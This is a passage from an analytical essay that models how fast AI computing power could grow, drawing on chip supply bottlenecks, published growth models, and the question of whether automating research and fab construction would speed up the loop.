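In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested making AI chips on older, 7-nanometre lines. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with a little over 1,000 trillion for the newer B100, and some of that gain came from better design. If the world has as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones and each provides half as much computing, using them all would increase computing output by 50 per cent, or about five months of growth at recent rates.

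Dylan Patel replied that operations per second understate the gap. Large models run on many chips at once, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. He says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as its earlier Hopper chips, although both use the same generation of manufacturing process. This is a good reason not to bring back the A100, but it also shows how much design can achieve without a better process, so a new 7-nanometre chip might do fairly well. He accepts that companies may try this if computing becomes valuable enough. But the chips would still need HBM, so older processes can't help much while it is scarce.

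A second option is to replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which would give three to four times as many gigabytes per wafer but transfer data so slowly that the processor would be idle most of the time. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less.

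Slower chips might still suit AI agents that work for hours without supervision. Dylan Patel doubts there is much demand for slower service. He estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed. Anthropic doesn't offer this, which he takes as a sign that customers won't wait. That is reasonable evidence about today's customers, but a longer shortage could make more of them accept slower service.

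The quickest option is to get more from machines that fabs already have. ASML sells upgrades that let installed EUV machines process more wafers, and Tom's Hardware reports that strong demand for them helped lift ASML's service revenue about €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026. ASML's next model is 13 per cent faster than its current one. If upgrades sped up 340 installed machines by the same percentage, fabs would gain the equivalent of 44 new machines, which ASML would need about eight months to build at its 2026 rate.

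## What speed the measured numbers allow

Bottlenecks limit how many more chips a dollar buys in a given year, but the speed of the loop also depends on how much revenue the chips generate, what research achieves and how long each step takes. A small model can combine these measurements to help show which numbers matter and where the published models are weak. It is an illustration and does not come from a published source.

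### When growth accelerates

Let C be the stock of AI computing power. Suppose that chip owners spend a fixed share of their revenue, and that three relationships hold:

revenue is proportional to C^η

chips made per year are proportional to spending^θ

research input is proportional to spending^κ

The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of revenue with respect to computing power. θ is the exponent ε/(1+ε) from the supply formula and is unrelated to the constant θ in the ideas production function. κ (kappa) reflects how little extra research labour can be bought, and *GATE* sets it at 0.35.

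A stock that is 1 per cent larger raises spending by η per cent. This adds ηθ per cent to the number of chips made each year and ηκ per cent to research, which eventually improves each chip by rηκ per cent. New computing power is the number of chips times their performance, so it rises by η(θ + rκ) per cent in total. Growth accelerates if:

η(θ + rκ) > 1

If the left-hand side is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth fades.

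Suppose η = 0.8, θ = 1/3 (a supply elasticity of 0.5) and κ = 0.35. If r is 5, the left-hand side is 0.8 × (0.33 + 1.75), or about 1.67, and growth accelerates. If r is 1, it is about 0.55 and growth fades. Growth accelerates only when r is above about 2.6. This threshold is much higher than the 1 that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use, because money loses some of its effect at each link.

The threshold is also close to the estimates of r. The Moore's law data give an r of about 5, but r would be about 2.6 if half of the progress had come from sources other than the research that Bloom and colleagues counted. We therefore can't tell from the historical record which side of the threshold the loop is on.

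Research contributes 1.4 of the 1.67, and making more chips contributes 0.27. But research takes time to improve performance per dollar. With *GATE*'s values, doubling research spending adds only 0.2 of a doubling in the first five years. Replacing rκ with 0.2 gives 0.8 × (0.33 + 0.2), or 0.43. So the loop can fade over the next five years even if it would accelerate over several decades.

### Checking the revenue link

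The value of 0.8 for η is an assumption. The growth rates that 80,000 Hours reports for frontier AI companies imply 1.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year, with outliers such as Anthropic, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of 3 by the logarithm of 3.3 gives an η of 0.92.

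Neither estimate separates the effect of more chips from that of better software. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. That has the same effect on capability as tripling the number of chips. If customers pay equally for both kinds of improvement:

η = log 3 ÷ (log 3.3 + log 3) ≈ 0.48

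The same correction lowers the 80,000 Hours figure from 1.2 to 0.64. That may be too large a reduction, because AI companies need chips to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. If those experiments produced the software gains, part of the gains should be attributed to the chips. A range of 0.5 to 1.2 seems fair, and 0.8 is near the middle.

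Revenue might also respond less in future. AI companies' income has to come from existing spending or from making the economy larger, and there is little sign so far that AI is making the economy larger. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. But people seem to value AI chatbots at far more than they pay for them, so companies may be able to collect more revenue from the chips they already have.

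The share of revenue that owners reinvest has less room to rise, since capital spending at the largest cloud companies had nearly reached their operating cash flow by mid-2026. Once a company reinvests everything it earns, its chip spending can grow only as fast as its revenue, unless it borrows or sells shares.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI labs finance their budgets largely through outside investment based on expected revenue. If investors double a lab's budget because its latest model is more capable, the budget responds to computing power even though customers haven't paid anything extra. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring that response directly, and list the effect of AI capabilities on labs' financing costs among the data they would like to have. For now, a high η in a boom may partly reflect investors' optimism.

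### What a delay does to speed

The acceleration condition doesn't say how fast the loop runs. The simplest way to add speed is to take the borderline case, in which twice the stock buys exactly twice as much new computing power, and to assume that the new chips depend on the stock τ (tau) years earlier:

dC/dt = a × C(t − τ)

Here a is the amount of new computing power that each unit of the old stock pays for in a year. If C grows at a constant rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), and substituting this into the equation gives:

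g = a × e^(−gτ)

When a is 1 and there is no delay, g is 1 and computing power doubles every 0.7 years. A three-year delay lowers g to about 0.35, and computing power then doubles every two years. Growth is slower because the chips that existed three years ago pay for today's purchases, and the stock was only about a third as large then. Quadrupling a would make the loop four times as fast if there were no delay, but with the three-year delay it raises g only to about 0.62.

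| Doubling time | No delay | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| a = 1 | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| a = 2 | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| a = 4 | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

Rental prices give a rough estimate of a. At the rents that Carpinelli and colleagues collected, a fully used rack of processors earns 1.4 to 2.2 times its installation cost each year, after running costs. An owner would reach an a of 1 by reinvesting about 45 per cent of that income at the top of this range, or about 70 per cent at the bottom. But part of the rent comes from investors. If customers' payments to AI labs covered only half of the rent, a would fall to 0.5 and the doubling time with a three-year delay would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 years.

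Sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so *g* is 0.92. With a three-year delay, that pace would require *a* to be 0.92 × 2.5³, or about 14, but no chip earns 14 times its cost in a year. With a six-month delay, *a* would need to be only 1.45, which is within the range suggested by the rents.

A short delay was possible while TSMC could move wafers from phones to AI chips. As those wafers run out, more of the growth has to wait for new fabs. If *a* stays at 1.45 and the delay is three years, computing power would double every 20 months instead of every nine.

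Outside finance can shorten the delay as well as raise *a*. If Nvidia and its customers commit money two years before the revenue arrives, chipmakers can start building two years sooner. This would cut a three-year delay to one year. If *a* is 1, the doubling time would fall from 2.0 to 1.2 years. Nvidia's current commitments are mostly too short for this.

### Why a fixed delay rules out a singularity

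Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. Many models of AI progress leave it out and treat feedback as continuous. When returns are high enough, these models predict a singularity, a date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so a singularity in a model is a sign that growth will be extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

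Ord shows that a loop with a fixed generation time can't produce a singularity, however strong the returns, because only a finite number of passes fit into any finite period and each pass adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite time.

Ord describes a thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computers do the research that keeps Moore's law going. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The next takes one year, because the computers doing the research are twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Fabs would interrupt this series early on, because doubling computer speed doesn't halve the time needed to build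 and equip a plant. Ord expects every loop to run into some minimum time. He estimates that loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography.

A long generation time also makes it hard to tell an accelerating loop from a fading one. Suppose a pass takes three years and the first pass doubles the stock. The table uses the values of η(θ + rκ) calculated above. It counts the full long-run return to research in every pass, which exaggerates the difference between the rows.

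| Value of η(θ + rκ) | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (fading) | 2 times | 3.5 times | 5.4 times | 8 times |
| 1 (steady) | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1.67 (accelerating) | 2 times | 5.2 times | 21 times | 176 times |

After six years, the accelerating loop has only about 50 per cent more computing power than the fading one. The gap becomes enormous later, but forecasts for the rest of this decade depend much more on a and τ than on whether the loop passes the test for acceleration.

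### A network of research loops

The most general published condition comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Their model links several kinds of research, so that progress in one makes the others more productive. It also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops exceeds the diminishing returns to research. With their estimates of the returns, the condition is:

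f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI has automated: f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, f_A in research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and f_Y in the production of ordinary goods and services.

The coefficient of 5 on hardware research matches the r from the Moore's law data. At that value, automating just over 20 per cent of hardware research would be enough for explosive growth, even if AI automated nothing else. The other coefficients are far lower, so automating all general research would not be enough on its own. If AI automated the same share of all four kinds of work, the threshold would be about 13 per cent.

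The hardware threshold is 1/r, so it is only as reliable as the estimate that r is 5. It rises to 38 per cent if r is 2.6 and to 100 per cent if r is 1.

In one simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of work in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Putting those shares into the condition shows where the explosive growth comes from:

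1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 ≈ 1.33

Software research brings the total exactly to the threshold, and hardware research provides about three-quarters of the amount above it. But a better chip design helps only after a fab has made the chips. A new manufacturing generation takes TSMC five to seven years, so a six-year forecast leaves time for at most one.

The model also simplifies the economic loop too much. It assumes that investment turns into chips one for one, with no construction delay and no rise in chip prices, which amounts to setting θ at 1 and τ at 0. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues themselves consider the investment rates implied by their calibration unrealistic. These problems don't make the condition wrong as a guide to whether growth would eventually accelerate, but the six-year date shouldn't be treated as a forecast of when the world would have the chips.

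### GATE's price for haste

*GATE* handles the supply of chips more realistically, by making rapid expansion expensive. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With a scale parameter set to 1 for simplicity, the formula for the cost, compared with buying the same chips at the normal price, becomes:

cost multiple = ((1 + x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χx)

The exponent χ (chi) controls how steeply costs rise. *GATE* considers values above 2, based partly on VerWey's construction times. If χ is 3, adding 10 per cent to the stock in a year costs 1.1 times the normal price, doubling it costs 2.3 times, and adding 150 per cent, which is close to the current rate, costs 3.25 times.

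The formula implies that θ falls as the stock grows faster. When the stock grows by 10 per cent a year, spending 1 per cent more buys 0.91 per cent more chips. When it grows by 150 per cent, the same increase buys only 0.52 per cent more, and the figure approaches 1/χ, or one-third, when growth is very fast. This seems better than a constant θ because it allows for both high elasticity in slow historical growth and low elasticity in a boom.

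*GATE* still has no construction delay. Its equation for the chip stock adds new chips in the same period as the investment, so enough spending can produce them immediately. In 2026, by contrast, memory buyers paid several times the normal price and got little extra memory. Rising costs can approximate the effect of a delay when growth is moderate, but not during a sudden surge.

The model also assumes that chips lose 30 per cent of their computing power each year through failures and obsolescence, which slows the loop. With a = 1 and a three-year delay, subtracting this loss in the growth equation lengthens the doubling time from 2.0 to 3.2 years. The 30 per cent is on the high side, since 80,000 Hours expects a chip to last four to six years.

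Better hardware also improves only new chips, while better software improves every chip in use. If purchases only replace the 30 per cent of chips lost each year, a sudden doubling of software efficiency would double useful computing power immediately, but a doubling of hardware performance per dollar would raise it by only 30 per cent in the first year. The difference is smaller in a boom, when most chips in use are new.

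*GATE* can produce either gradual or explosive automation, depending on the settings, as its published charts illustrate. Epoch AI lists the cost of rapidly expanding computing power among the model's highly uncertain inputs. The model also idealises investment decisions. A single planner, who normally knows how AI will develop, makes them for everyone's benefit. An optional setting makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate all work, which Epoch AI expects to delay investment. That version is closer to the position of TSMC, which has to decide whether to build fabs without knowing whether AI demand will last.

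### Why the AI research loop falls short

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. They conclude that it couldn't yet. Their calculation covers the loop in which AI improves the algorithms behind the next AI, and has three parts:

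strength of loop = return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests, and find that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5 per cent on the scale they use. So the loop is strong enough if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

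The available evidence suggests that each extra point on a model's score raises productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that using it made them four times as productive. Compounding 9 per cent over 16 points gives about a fourfold gain (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the effect per point is rising, so the loop could pass the threshold in the near future.

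At 9 per cent, the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. This figure is not directly about chips, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the calibration of the economic loops to future work. But they do show that growth accelerates if the strength of the research loop plus the strength of the loops through revenue exceeds 1.

One of these loops runs from training chips to better AI, then to revenue and more training chips. Its strength is η, assuming that investment in chips rises one for one with output. With η at 0.8, the total would be 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, well above the threshold. If chip output responds less than one for one, by a factor θ, the loop's strength falls to ηθ. With θ at one-third, the total is only 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87.

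Together, the research and revenue loops would need a supply elasticity (θ) of about 0.5 to accelerate. Supply has responded less than that over booms of a year or two, but the historical elasticity of wafer capacity was 0.6 to 0.9. This suggests that the two loops could accelerate together once new fabs open, even if each is too weak to do so alone. The calculation leaves out better chips and the use of computing for research, both of which would strengthen the loop.

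Cunningham and colleagues say their economic loop can also describe a single company, which can buy more chips without much effect on their price. That assumption is reasonable for one buyer among many, but not for the AI industry as a whole, which now uses most of the world's HBM and N3 wafers.

### Doubling times

The measured values can now be combined into doubling times. Because research takes so long to affect chips, it's simplest to assume that performance per dollar keeps improving at a steady rate for now. Growth in computing power bought, in doublings per year, is then:

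ηθ × growth of the stock one delay earlier + growth of performance per dollar

The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, or 1.38 doublings. The long-run values assumed here are 0.8 for η, 0.75 for θ (the middle of the range for wafer capacity) and 27.5 per cent a year, or 0.35 doublings, for the gain in performance per dollar. With ηθ = 0.6, growth after one pass is 0.6 × 1.38 + 0.35 = 1.18 doublings a year, or one every 10 months. After many passes, it settles at 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.88 doublings a year, or one every 14 months.

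The table also gives a short-run case, an optimistic case, and the effect of changing one long-run value at a time. It assumes that outside finance keeps growing in line with revenue and that chipmakers invest a steady share of their sales. TSMC has done so, but memory makers haven't.

| Case | η | θ | Annual gain in performance per dollar | Doubling time after one pass | Doubling time eventually |
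|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | 0.8 | 0.33 | 27.5% | 17 months | 25 months |
| Long run | 0.8 | 0.75 | 27.5% | 10 months | 14 months |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.9 | 45% | 7 months | 2 months |
| Long run, supply responds more | 0.8 | 0.9 | 27.5% | 9 months | 10 months |
| Long run, revenue responds less | 0.5 | 0.75 | 27.5% | 14 months | 21 months |
| Long run, revenue responds more | 1.2 | 0.75 | 27.5% | 8 months | 3 months |
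| Long run, slow technical progress | 0.8 | 0.75 | 6% | 13 months | 57 months |
| Long run, fast technical progress | 0.8 | 0.75 | 45% | 9 months | 9 months |

Over the next few years, the doubling time depends most on θ. Raising θ from 0.33 to 0.9 cuts the doubling time after one pass from 17 months to 9, a larger change than the plausible ranges of η or technical progress produce. The short-run and long-run cases also fit the estimates from TSMC's planned capacity, which gave a doubling every 11 to 16 months once AI's share of advanced wafers stops growing.

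Later on, η and technical progress matter more, because their effects build up with each pass. The delay determines how soon that happens. A pass takes months if existing fabs can supply the chips, but three to five years if chipmakers have to build new ones. With three-year passes, computing power in the optimistic case would still take about five months to double in the ninth year, rather than two.

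Demand would limit the optimistic case long before then. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year, and world output is a little over $100 trillion. If chip spending started from $430 billion and grew as the optimistic case requires, it would exceed world output within six years. Even the long-run case requires spending of about $4 trillion a year after three years and $30 trillion after six. With η at 0.5, spending would reach about $4 trillion a year after six years, which is at least conceivable. Beyond the first three years, a doubling time of 14 to 21 months is therefore a better guide than the 10 months in the long-run case, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

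## Whether automation would change the relations

All the elasticities so far come from an industry in which people did the research, built the fabs and assembled the machines. If AI and robots took over that work, a dollar might buy far more extra chips than it ever has. The historical record can't rule this out, because it includes no period when chipmakers could expand their engineering workforce by producing more chips and robots.

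Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people limits how far AI chip manufacturing can grow over the next decade. They think growth in manufacturing alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the stock of 15 million H100 equivalents grew 2.5-fold a year and ran constantly, it would deliver about 2 × 10³³ by the end of 2034, a five-hundredth of that ceiling. The ceiling therefore hardly constrains current trends. The labour shortage behind it matters more, because AI might supply the skilled labour.

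### Which measured values could move

In the condition for acceleration, η(θ + rκ) > 1, κ was only 0.35 because a bigger research budget buys few extra engineers. If companies could rent as many AI researchers as they could pay for, κ would be close to 1. With η still at 0.8 and θ at one-third, the returns to research, r, needed for acceleration would fall from 2.6 to 0.9. Most estimates of r from the Moore's law data are well above 0.9, so the loop would probably accelerate if research were automated, whereas the historical record leaves open whether it would accelerate without automation.

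AIs doing chip research would supply only the thinking, so the historical r of about 5 would overstate their effect. Forethought still expects more than one doubling of performance for each doubling of thinking. It also expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI labs have little of it to train on, and testing a new idea often requires a physical experiment.

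If robots could build fabs and the machines inside them, chip output would respond more to spending (a higher θ), and new capacity might arrive sooner (a shorter delay, τ).

### Robots that build robots

Automation could bring a break with the past if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, including mines, power stations and factories. Doubling the number of robots would then at least double output, and more than double it if the robots also improved robot technology. Today's economy can't grow this way because it can reinvest output in factories but not in workers. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch AI modelling in which a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 raises world economic growth to 30 per cent a year. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

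Based on this reasoning, Forethought estimates an 80 per cent chance that chip production could sustain accelerating progress, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology. It puts the chance very roughly at 75 per cent for software research and chip technology together, and 90 per cent when chip production is also included.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that everything doubles. Twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs only if they also double the supply of EUV mirrors, purified chemicals and building sites. If people still have to polish the mirrors, the argument is much weaker, however cheap the robots are. Forethought considers natural resources that take more and more work to extract, and replies that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

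Robots may not be necessary at first. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial explosion that begins with AI directing human workers, followed by machines that can reproduce themselves and then by manufacturing with atomic precision. The first phase could matter a good deal for chips, since an inexperienced technician with expert advice from AI might do work that now takes years to learn.

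### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) bases its estimate of a million-fold improvement in chip technology on limits to energy efficiency. Landauer's limit allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so an ideal conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That is a three-million-fold improvement, or 21.5 doublings. Transistor counts doubled as many times between 1971 and 2014. Only about a 200-fold improvement, or 7.6 doublings, seems possible within the current paradigm.

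Forethought estimates how far chip production could grow from the energy the chips could use. It estimates that AI chips take 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000-fold growth, or 18 doublings. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

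It would be a long time before these limits slowed production. Even if chip output doubled every year, it would take 18 years to reach the limit on Earth. The 200-fold limit on the current paradigm is much nearer, but it applies to energy efficiency, not to the cost of a chip.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, to calculate how long the economy would take to reproduce its factories and machines if it reinvested all its output. He finds that, with the production methods of 2017, a fully automated economy could double about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

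The robots would be a good investment at almost any plausible price. A $30,000 robot that runs around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its cost in six weeks. Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his fuller calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, doesn't really support this. With factories staffed around the clock, making labour ten times as expensive to replace lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The economy would still be growing far faster than any in history.

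Construction delays have a similar effect. Materials go into a building gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. If the average delay is two years for capital in buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time again rises from about 11 months to 18. A later part of the series, which allows for better-adapted production methods, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. Delays matter more at that speed.

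The calculation is less informative about chips than about steel or machinery. Electronics make up only 6.4 per cent of the output of Binder's fastest-growing economy and data centres 0.5 per cent, so a long delay in building fabs hardly affects the total. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, resources tied up in a machine for three years before it produces anything could otherwise have grown 5.9-fold (e^(0.59 × 3) ≈ 5.9), but the economy can absorb that loss in a small industry. The model in effect assumes that fabs are ordered years ahead, which TSMC has been reluctant to do without knowing future demand. The 2017 tables also predate the use of EUV machines in volume production.

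Binder doesn't expect the present economy to switch at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. He estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

An annual doubling of fabs would be much faster than today's growth, at which the world's wafer capacity takes about 14 years to double. AI computing power, by contrast, already doubles in less than a year.

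### What sets the length of each step

The argument that automation would not change the relations starts with fabrication. Unlike fabrication, chip design is mostly thinking. Engineers choose the architecture, lay out the circuits and check them. The computation that adjusts a mask's pattern so that it prints correctly belongs with design, since better software or faster computers can shorten it.

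Raising the yield takes experiments on real wafers, because simulations miss many of the interactions between processing steps. A wafer goes through thousands of these steps, and a small change in one can cause defects several hundred steps later. Some defects appear only when the fab is running at high volume. Reliability tests can take weeks, because some faults appear only after that much use.

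Other steps take time even when nobody has anything left to learn. The authorities decide how long permits take. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and builders can't install machines until the cleanroom is built. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including its installation in the fab. A wafer can then spend months in the fab.

The table divides three projects into these kinds of work, counting only the months that add to a project's length and leaving out work done in parallel. The split is illustrative, but the totals for new fabs and new processes fall within the ranges TSMC's chief executive gave.

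| What sets the duration | New chip in an existing fab | New fab for an existing process | New process and its first fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 15 months | 4 months | 18 months |
| Experiments and tests | 5 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Processing wafers | 7 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Building and installing | 0 | 24 months | 20 months |
| Permits | 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Total | 27 months | 48 months | 72 months |
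| Total if thinking is instant | 12 months | 44 months | 54 months |

If thinking took no time, a new chip would take less than half as long to develop, but a new fab would take only 8 per cent less time to build. AI researchers would therefore speed up the development of better chips much more than the production of additional ones. Forethought similarly notes that fabs can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first.

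Suppose each unit of computing power earns enough to buy 1.45 new units a year, as in the earlier example, and every new chip has to wait for a new fab. If a fab takes 48 months from decision to full output, the delay equation implies that computing power doubles every 24 months. Cutting the delay to 44 months shortens the doubling time only to 22 months. If robots could cut the delay to one year, the doubling time would be 12 months.

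If all these physical limits hold, AI that does every office job at ten times human speed might raise the growth rate of advanced chip capacity by only 20 to 30 per cent over the first two or three years, from 14 per cent a year to about 17 or 18. After three years, capacity would be at most 11 per cent higher than without the AI. The 20 to 30 per cent is a guess based on how fabs work now, but it is roughly what one would expect from the table if AI can't build anything.

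Humanoid robots might not change the guess much if they only replaced the people inside finished fabs, but their larger use would be building more fabs and lithography machines. In advanced fabs, machines already move and process the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a very expensive machine, so fab operators would want months of evidence that robots were more reliable than technicians.

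### Can thinking replace experiments?

The table assumes that better thinking leaves the number of experiments unchanged, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose a fab needs six rounds of test wafers to reach a good yield, and each round takes three months in the fab and one month of analysis, for a total of 24 months. Instant analysis would reduce the total to 18 months. If AI also chose the experiments well enough to need only three rounds, the work would take nine months.

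AI could also plan more experiments to run in parallel, though these would use machine time that could otherwise go to making chips for customers. Forethought argues that once AI has sped up the quickest steps, the resulting innovations will shorten the slow ones, for example by making fabs faster to build.

Sceptics reply that chip companies already have strong reasons to cut the number of rounds. A large 2-nanometre fab ties up about $28 billion while engineers work on its yield. If clever planning could halve that time, thousands of well-paid engineers have missed something worth billions. This objection is fair for small improvements in planning, but weaker against AI that could track every machine's history and thousands of interacting steps at once, which no engineer can do.

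### The tasks left to people

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that automation would bring explosive growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. The scarce tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output, so doing more of the others adds little.

How much little depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is well below 1. If σ is 0.5, output compared with its starting level is:

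output = 1 ÷ (share automated ÷ gain in automated tasks + share left to people)

Automating 90 per cent of tasks and making them 100 times as productive raises output 9.2-fold, and even making them infinitely productive raises it only tenfold. A hundredfold increase would require automating 99 per cent of tasks. This assumes that the people doing the remaining tasks do not increase in number or productivity.

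Jones and Tonetti simulate the US economy under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until the last weak links disappear around 2060. To measure past automation, they asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic", and they describe all the numbers as preliminary.

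The dates depend heavily on how soon automation arrives. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in their fastest case. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

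Binder answers that people will move to the tasks that remain. If they still have to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. He thinks we will probably have automated the last tasks by then. This argument works well for jobs that many people can learn, but in the chip industry the remaining task might be making EUV mirrors, which fewer than 1,000 specialists do now. Growing that workforce 20-fold would mean retraining up to 19,000 people, which would be slow unless AI also made the training much faster. And if the last obstacle is a two-month test, extra workers won't shorten it.

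Chipmaking may also always need some human labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour stays necessary, even with unlimited computing power, if one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost. Nobody has shown that chipmaking contains such a task. A task that is only expensive to automate would be a smaller obstacle, because chipmakers could pay a great deal to automate it. *GATE* represents the relationship between human and AI work with a single constant parameter, though Epoch AI expects the real relationship to be more varied and to change over time.

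The 20 per cent threshold for hardware research from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues illustrates that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept this as indirect evidence but note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

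### What AI companies' own experience shows

Some of the most detailed evidence on automated technical work comes from AI companies' software research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are company claims about who does the work, not measurements of how much sooner it gets finished. Chan and colleagues also warn that success on tests doesn't always make people more productive in practice.

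Claims about AI in chipmaking need the same care. Suppose a design company reports that AI makes its engineers twice as fast. In the table, that would cut the time for a new chip by 28 per cent, from 27 months to 19.5. A tenfold speedup in mask calculations that used to take two weeks would bring the chip forward by less than two weeks. A fab that predicts defects more accurately may get more working chips from each wafer without processing any wafer faster. The most useful measurement for the loop would be the time from starting a design, or from approving a fab, to volume production, compared with similar projects that didn't use AI.

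Chan and colleagues expect software to respond first because companies can use improved AI for further research almost immediately, while hardware is delayed by manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Fast progress in software is therefore poor evidence that fabs will speed up. It does make it more plausible that chip companies will have a supply of AI researchers, which is the part of the argument that affects κ.

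### Observations that would separate the two views

The disagreement is mostly about things people could measure. The thresholds below are rough judgements, and each assumes AI can already do nearly all office work.

| Measurement | Recent value | If automation breaks the pattern | If physical limits dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from construction to first production | About two years | Under one year for an advanced fab | Still close to two years |
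| EUV machines shipped each year | 44 in 2025, about 110 possible in 2028 | 200 or more within two years | Growth close to existing plans |
| Rounds of test wafers needed for a good yield | Varies by process | Falls by half or more | Stays the same, with faster analysis between rounds |
| Human work needed to build another robot | Most of it | Falls towards zero across the supply chain | Falls, but specialists remain essential |

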